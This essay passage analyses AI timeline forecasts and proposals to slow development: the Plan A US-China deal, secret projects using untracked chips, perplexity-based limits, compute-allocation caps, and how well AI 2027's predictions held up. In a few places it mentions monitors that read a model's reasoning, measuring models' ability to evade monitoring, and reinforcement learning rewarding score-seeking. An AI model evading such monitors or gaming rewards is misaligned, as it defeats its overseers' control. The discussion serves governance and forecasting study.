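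Products and research also compete less than FutureSearch assumed. Coding agents help both customers and an AI company's own researchers, and the revenue pays for chips. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently from the AI 2027 team, says that company revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. Still, no company has shown that it devotes most of its resources to internal use. In April FutureSearch moved its forecast for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031 and noted how small a part China had played so far.

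The AI Futures Project's current dates already assume an all-out pace, so a forecaster shouldn't move them earlier to account for racing. A pause by one company wouldn't delay them much, because its closest rivals would soon take the lead. A delay of years would require those rivals to slow down too, which is why *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a deal between the major powers, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

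## How agreed limits on AI development change the forecast

In *AI 2027*, a slowdown by one company delays superintelligence by only four months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends a course called Plan A, describes what could happen if the United States and China agreed on limits.

### The pace in Plan A

In Plan A, the two governments make their deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project puts it in 2030. The authors don't expect governments to follow the plan, but they intend the later events in the scenario as a conditional forecast of what would happen if governments did.

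*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) outlines how AI development would proceed under agreed limits. The parties control the supply of chips and track 98.5% of them in data centres that both sides can audit. AI improves quickly in the early 2030s, but the parties cap its abilities and raise the cap in steps. In the mid-2030s, when the best models match human geniuses, the parties pause for alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Companies then deploy millions of genius-level AIs before anyone builds a superintelligence.

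All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the parties decide what to regulate. They can hardly restrict a dangerous line of research they don't know about.

The scenario's dates already look late. In November, forecasters at the same project moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. If the takeoff then lasted two years, superintelligence would arrive in 2029, the year of the deal. The plan also allows one to two years to develop ways to check compliance without relying on trust. If the November dates are right, a deal signed in 2029 deserves little weight in the forecast, and whether governments could agree on something cruder in 2027 deserves more.

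The deal's effect on an overall forecast depends on how likely the deal is. Suppose superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 without a deal and a 5% chance with one. If an effective deal has a 10% chance of being in force early enough, the overall probability is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5%, or 63.5%. The possibility of a deal hardly changes the most likely dates, but it makes arrival in the late 2030s considerably more likely.

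### Why AI still advances quickly

Plan A slows AI mainly by holding back better algorithms, while the world keeps building chips. It also limits how much of the compute from those chips goes into training more capable models. Together, the two restrictions slow the growth of effective compute.

A rough calculation shows how tight the limits would have to be to delay superintelligence until 2040. Suppose AI in 2029 is about as good as human experts, and superintelligence requires a million times as much effective compute. At the tenfold yearly growth that Forethought assumes for recent years, this would take six years, and far less if AI sped up the research. Over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, effective compute could therefore grow only 3.5-fold a year. If software efficiency still doubled every year, training compute could grow only 1.75-fold a year. With a three-year pause, effective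 compute could grow about 5.6-fold a year in the other eight years.

Growth of 3.5-fold a year is still a little more than half the recent pace on a logarithmic scale. Most of the delay in this example comes from preventing the acceleration that automated research would otherwise cause.

A ceiling on ability also still allows companies to run more AIs as they add chips. They can employ these AIs in offices and laboratories and use them to design robots. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If a deal like this seems likely, forecasts of unemployment should therefore change much less than forecasts of superintelligence.

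*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the authors, puts more weight on how much effort goes into safety and how large a "safety tax" developers can accept than on the number of years gained. The safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes with making AI safer. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, another author explains that many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for many years and could use them to work on unsolved problems. The same author concedes that making AIs philosophically competent may be very difficult and wishes the team had thought about it more.

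### Could a hidden project overtake everyone?

If inspectors find 98.5% of a country's chips, its government could use the other 1.5% for a secret project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* discusses this possibility and forecasts that such a project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

The formulas used for today's research give a similar answer. With 1.5% of the country's compute, the project's training runs are 67 times smaller than the country's could be. If software normally improves tenfold a year, making up that shortfall takes 1.8 years of normal progress. But the project also has 67 times less compute for experiments, so by Redwood Research's formula its software improves at 0.015<sup>0.45</sup>, or 15%, of the normal pace, even with as much research labour as before. At that pace, making up the shortfall takes 12 years.

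Even then, the project would only have made up for its shortage of chips. Secrecy would probably leave it with fewer people too, and with a quarter of the normal labour it would take 26 years instead of 12. But the calculation assumes a constant pace. If the project's own AIs did more of the research as they improved, and returns to software research stayed high enough, it could finish much sooner.

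Published research is a more serious problem for the estimate, because a secret project can copy improvements from other people's papers instead of finding them with its own few chips. The table shows how long the project would take to make up the 67-fold shortfall using only published improvements.

| Yearly improvement in public software | Years to make up the shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 19 |
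| 1.5-fold | 10 |
| 2-fold | 6 |
| 3-fold | 4 |
| 10-fold | 2 |

So the hidden project needs more than a decade only if the deal keeps public software progress below about 1.5-fold a year, which is far slower than any of the usual estimates of today's pace.

A defender of the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that radically better designs that work with little compute have been rare, and sees no clear reason why Plan A would produce more of them. The Transformer offers some support for this view, since it helped more in large training runs than in small ones. A small project may therefore gain less from published improvements than the table assumes. But many ordinary improvements would be enough to shorten the wait, even without a radically new design.

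Keeping the research secret would create another problem. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could run it on hidden chips. Publishing the research would at least warn everyone that such a method exists.

The hidden project must also avoid detection for all those years. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the deal becomes more stable once lie detectors for people work well, since an official who refuses to take a test then needs an excuse. Such detectors could make a long-running secret project very hard to sustain, but only if they arrive before the project succeeds. The plan also assumes it will take about ten years for new ways of obtaining compute to make it possible to build a supply that inspectors can't track, after which even a perfect count of the old chips would not be enough.

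### If the deal collapses

A deal that starts in 2029 has to survive for 11 years to delay superintelligence until 2040. If the chance of collapse is 5% each year, the deal has a 57% chance of lasting that long, and if it is 10%, the chance falls to 31%. These yearly probabilities are examples, but a forecaster should not simply replace 2030 with 2040 once governments sign, because the deal could collapse before then.

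A collapse of the deal could also leave the world closer to superintelligence than before. Thomas Larsen, who helped write *Plan A*, discusses this objection and says Tom Davidson compares the extra chips built under the deal to "dry tinder" (Larsen, 2026). The rules stop companies from using those chips for the research most likely to start an intelligence explosion, but companies could quickly switch them to that research if the rules failed.

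Suppose the number of chips doubles every year during a six-year deal, and companies then use all of them for research. They would have 64 times as much compute for experiments as when the deal began. Under Redwood Research's formula, this alone would make software progress 64<sup>0.45</sup>, or 6.5, times as fast. A takeoff that would otherwise last two years would then last less than four months. AI labour also runs on chips, so the real speed-up could be larger.

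Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side makes its chips vulnerable to the other, so that neither can expect to break the deal and keep its data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that building more compute is worthwhile if the parties prepare for a breakdown in this way, because the economic benefits of the extra compute give countries a reason to stay in the deal.

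The threat could deter a government that plans to cheat openly. It is less convincing if the deal fails gradually, because leaders might hesitate to attack data centres over an ambiguous violation. Davidson's objection therefore remains strong. A forecast should allow for a very short takeoff if the deal collapses, as well as a longer wait beforehand.

### Fewer chips or a long halt

Governments could instead limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. Larsen considers this variant promising because it would avoid a build-up of idle compute and be easier to enforce. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect new algorithmic ideas. One contributor to the scenario guesses that heavy restrictions on compute could by themselves cause a delay of 15 to 30 years.

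The delay would depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is β in Kwa's model. If software efficiency starts out improving tenfold a year, and labour and compute then stay constant, a thousandfold gain takes about 10 years when β is 0.3 and 59 years when it is 0.65. AI labour would shorten both times, since better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Restricting chips does little to hold back a hidden project if the latest algorithms are public.

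*AI 2040* includes a longer halt, called Plan S, among its alternatives. Kokotajlo has called it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Supporters of a halt hope that people would use the time to understand AI much better or to find a safer way to build it. The main objection is that the agreement would eventually fail, and the race would restart without the years of experience with human-level AI that Plan A provides.

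*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt development towards superintelligence. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and stop dangerous research, while people could keep using current, safe AI. Much of the treaty deals with verification because the parties would not trust one another.

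A limit on training runs would not be enough without the restrictions on research. If software improved tenfold a year, then after three years a run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that would have required a run 1,000 times larger at the start. The research ban closes this gap, but monitoring research is harder than monitoring chip use. If the treaty worked, the date of superintelligence would depend mostly on how long it lasted, and models of technical progress would mainly help to estimate what happened after it ended.

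### Perplexity as a limit

An agreement among AI companies to limit development needs a measurable ceiling. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which is calculated from a model's pretraining loss, as the measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of modern AI consists of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or compress, a huge body of data.

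A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the correct token at position *i* a probability of *p*<sub>i</sub>, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln(*p*<sub>i</sub>)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

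Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. Companies would agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. That milestone might be a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Later limits would have their own milestones.

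A limit at a loss of 0.7 could take effect soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. However, the new trend covers less than a year, and OpenAI's test set is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

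### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded in December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave several reasons not to rely on it alone. He also wants to collaborate on shared measures.

The first is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's reply, lists these examples, with scores from Anthropic's index of general capability.

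| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. If Anthropic's index has a similar scale to Epoch AI's, the gap is about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

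Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. This suggests that if companies had adopted a limit on loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, they could still have made most of the progress that followed.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the effect from models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit would slow growth of 15 points a year to about 8. Ivanov treats halving the pace as the most that a limit could achieve, since companies would move people and compute from pretraining to other methods. But those methods might also run out of easy gains sooner, so the effect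 could be larger or smaller than estimated.

Kaplan also objects that a company could change its loss without making its models less capable, for example by altering its training data or the test format. Companies can't compare their scores directly, because each uses private code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers Anthropic's average loss per token.

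Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 0.76 per token, for a total of 988. Another company's model splits the same passage into 1,600 tokens and has a loss of 0.65 per token, for a total of 1,040. The second model has the lower loss per token but predicts the passage less well, because its total loss is higher. Dividing the total by the number of characters would make the two models comparable if both companies used the same text. They would also need to keep that text out of their training data, which is one reason to let an outside body hold it.

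Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because it rewards models for getting high scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, so the next models could improve very quickly when the limit rose.

Anthropic would combine loss with measures of general capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. This is a better basis for a limit on automated research because the last measure tracks the feedback loop directly. But estimates of the speed-up still differ widely, even for the same company in the same month. Loss is precise, so it could serve as an early warning, with the decision to stop development based on the other measures.

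The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays on the proposal names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company may therefore be willing to pause alone, but its rivals would need a way to check that it had.

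### Limits on research compute and AI researchers

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, propose limiting what companies do with their chips. In one example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for research on more capable AI from 66% to 20%. It uses 51% to serve customers, so it can still earn money from its chips.

By Redwood Research's formula, cutting experiment compute by a factor of 3.3 slows software progress to 58% of its previous pace if labour stays the same. If training runs shrink by the same factor, a company also loses about ten months of growth in training compute, assuming this compute normally quadruples every year. After that one-time loss, its training runs can grow as fast as its total stock of chips.

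To verify the cut, each company would record what every job on its chips was for, and auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but think further checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. Anthropic already publishes figures on how it allocates compute and plans to let outside evaluators verify such measurements (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The hardest part may be classifying jobs, since a better way to train a coding tool for customers can also speed up research.

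The various limits would slow different parts of development.

| Limit | What it mainly slows | What can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Better base models | Reinforcement learning and tools |
| Size of training runs | Larger models | Software efficiency |
| Share of compute for research | Experiments and training | Ideas that need little compute |
| Supply of chips | Training, experiments and the number of AIs | Public algorithms |
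| AI doing AI research | The feedback loop | Human research and larger training runs |

Some American politicians want to ban the feedback loop. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

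The narrower ban would have a modest effect at first. If the progress multiplier is 1.5 and half of progress comes from growth in compute, AI makes the overall pace (1.5 + 1) / 2 = 1.25 times what it would be without AI. A complete ban on AI help would then slow progress by a fifth. At a multiplier of 25, the overall pace would be 13 times the pace without AI, so the same ban would slow progress by 92%. The ban is therefore most useful if it takes effect before full automation, while companies have less to lose by accepting it.

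The effect of a ban would also depend on what lawmakers chose to prohibit. Banning only research led by AI would leave most of today's coding help in place, since Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's new code but leads only about a quarter of its research. Almost every researcher's job would change if the ban covered all AI help. If only the United States adopted a ban, Chinese developers, who are now perhaps seven to nine months behind, could continue automating their research and eventually take the lead.

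## Checking forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet test forecasts of a takeoff or an agreed slowdown, because neither has happened. But AI 2027 also made dated predictions about 2025 and 2026, and its writers have twice compared them with what happened.

### Measuring the pace

To grade a scenario, a forecaster lists the predictions that have come due, measures the outcome of each, and works out how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The scenario predicted that valuations would reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. The increase took six months instead of the predicted two, so on this measure the pace was about a third of the predicted one.

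In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, a figure the group repeated in April. Results varied widely between predictions. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, barely above the starting point of 72% and far below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

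Two of the grades depend heavily on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' published curve, but that curve contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the underlying model. Although the published curve is the fairer standard for judging the forecasters, the typical run is more useful for predicting what comes next.

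AI's effect on software research looked far behind the schedule in AI 2027, partly because the scenario's starting value was too high. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which AI slowed developers down, and the forecasters then lowered their estimate for early 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that AI's help did grow during 2025, but only to about the level the scenario had started from.

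In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It had also changed its method, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions, most of which had been on pace. The two estimates are therefore only roughly comparable, but if we compare them anyway, reality kept up with the scenario in 2026. At 65%, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 80%, the midpoint of the new range, the 16.5 months to mid-August 2026 covered 13.2 months, so the last 7.5 months covered 7.3.

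### Hits and misses

AI 2027's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. The scenario was also right that assistants for errands such as ordering food would struggle to find users. But it put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo found a lead of zero to two months.

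The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. The AI Futures Project saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort. The scenario's figures for China were more accurate. Its 12% share of world compute still seemed reasonable, and its six-month lag was close to the seven months the project derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lifland and colleagues had estimated the lag at four months in another version of the same update, but doubted that figure because China had no model as good as Claude Mythos Preview.

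The forecasters consider their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. A commenter objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. The survey deserves more weight than the forecasters' impression, though one survey question is a narrow measure of public attention.

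The forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 survey made a similar mistake. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast was for 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

### Converting the pace into a date

If the rest of the scenario stretches by the same factor, then

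months from publication to milestone = months in the scenario / pace

In the story, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. The table shows when an automated coder would arrive at different paces of progress.

| Pace | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest February average across categories | April 2028 |
| 65% | February's main result | December 2027 |
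| 75% | Kokotajlo's choice in August | August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of February's individual predictions | May 2027 |
| 90% | Top of August's range | March 2027 |

The February data alone support dates almost a year apart. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first to stop compute from dominating. This is sensible, because they are much less sure what abilities a given amount of compute will produce than how much compute companies will have. But averaging this way moves the date from May to December.

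Dropping a category can matter as much. Suppose six categories average 75%, and one of them, public salience, shows no progress. Without it, the average is 90% and the automated coder arrives five months earlier. One of the forecasters later agreed that they perhaps should have left it out, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

The next grading will have a similar problem with research speed. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If the true figure at the leading company is 1.5, progress has only reached the scenario's level for early 2026, which is about 50% of the scenario's pace. But METR's November assessment of Anthropic implies a figure above 2, which is ahead of the scenario.

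At 65% of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and when they adjusted for this with the AI Futures Model, they got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### How the forecasters' medians moved

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) has a table of the authors' past median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025. The table also includes later updates and medians for an automated coder.

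| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, expert-level AI | Lifland, expert-level AI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

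News reports overstated how much later the forecasts moved in 2025. The Guardian and others compared the forecasters' later medians with 2027, the year in the scenario's title. But 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* stated at the time that his median had already moved to 2028. The most likely year and the median can move in opposite directions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, although his median had become earlier.

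Most of the delay in the model's dates in December 2025 came from corrections. With median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

- Two years came from correcting how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding, which included fixing a bug.
- One year came from including compute for experiments.
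- One year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- One year came from new parameter values, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

At least three of the five years therefore came from corrections that the forecasters could have made in April 2025. Only the 0.6 years clearly came from a prediction that had proved wrong.

New evidence contributed more to the move back towards earlier dates in April 2026. AI Futures Project cited the strong results of new models, especially Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the change came from METR's revised test suite, which showed a faster trend even for models that were already out. The small net change in August came from a new forecasting method, better evidence about research taste and a correction that pushed dates later. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic moved the forecasts again.

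Kokotajlo's median forecast was 3.2 years away in April 2025 and about 2.2 years away in August 2026, so it came one year closer in 16 months. This matters because a forecast that always stays the same distance away should lose credibility.

### What outside forecasters expect

Outside forecasts range over nearly a century, partly because they refer to different milestones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). It asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI has to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

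Experts and superforecasters both gave the event an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' chance by 2039 is about 0.8 × 25% = 20%, and their median moves to roughly 2058.

The other forecasts set very different conditions:

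| Forecast | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI, as its own question defines it | February 2033 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
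| Play-money market, November 2025 | AI does AI research better than the average researcher does without AI | 72% before 2030 |
| FutureSearch, October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports crossing its threshold for AI research | 31% before the end of 2027 |

In 2023, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every job 69 years after they could do every task, which shows how strongly wording affects these surveys. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

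Forecasts for the automation of AI research itself give earlier dates. Before his update, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, had put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at only about 15%. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects a proof of concept within a year or two, though not in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and staff at AI companies tend to expect automation sooner than outsiders do.

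The play-money market *When will AI be better than humans at AI research* deserves little weight, because few people traded on it and it would count an AI that beat researchers in just one field. Its prices are also odd. A 72% chance before 2030 and a 76% chance before 2035 imply that if it doesn't happen before 2030, there is only a one-in-seven chance that it will happen before 2035. The estimate from FutureSearch (2026) has a stricter condition. It requires a company to report that it has crossed a threshold, and a company could automate much of its research without reporting this.

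Definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel. Kokotajlo's milestone requires AI to match top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile, yet his August median was more than 20 years earlier than the panel's. Cost, commercial release and the need for the panel to agree might account for a few years of the gap, and the rest comes from disagreement about AI.

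The panel's short-term forecasts are a reason to doubt its later dates. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had reached three hours and six minutes. At a doubling time of four months, AI would reach eight hours less than six months later. AI had also reached scores on a programming test years before the panel expected. But someone who thinks such tests are a poor measure of professional work could accept these errors and still expect AGI around 2050.

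### Limits of grading

The AI 2027 forecasters chose the metrics, the weights and some of the measurements used to grade their own forecast. They don't seem to have made these choices to look good, since their main result of 65% was lower than the 75% or 84% they could have reported. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable, finding progress about one month behind the scenario after roughly six months. Still, the grade for research speed depends on the forecasters' own estimate of how much AI helps.

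Graders have less freedom in judging a forecast if they set their criteria in advance. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judges three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four either open or too early to grade, and it specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because time horizons, revenue and coding uplift gave similar dates. He also moved his forecast one month earlier because of AI 2027's pace. But that pace is partly an average of the same three measures, so it adds little independent evidence. If four estimates are each typically wrong by a year and their errors are unrelated, averaging them cuts the error to six months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging only cuts it to about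 11 months. The group had the same problem in April 2025, when two versions of its model put a superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028, and both overestimated how much AI would speed up research before then.

Early events are a weak test of claims about takeoff. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores imply. Suppose a fast and a slow takeoff seem equally likely, and AI 2027's forecast of coding in early 2026 had an 80% chance of coming true if takeoff is fast and a 60% chance if it is slow. Seeing the forecast come true would raise the probability of a fast takeoff only from 50% to 57%.

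METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled is a better test of the feedback loop, because a strong speed-up before full automation is much less likely if the loop is weak. But the finding comes from a period when people led most of the research and the company kept adding chips.
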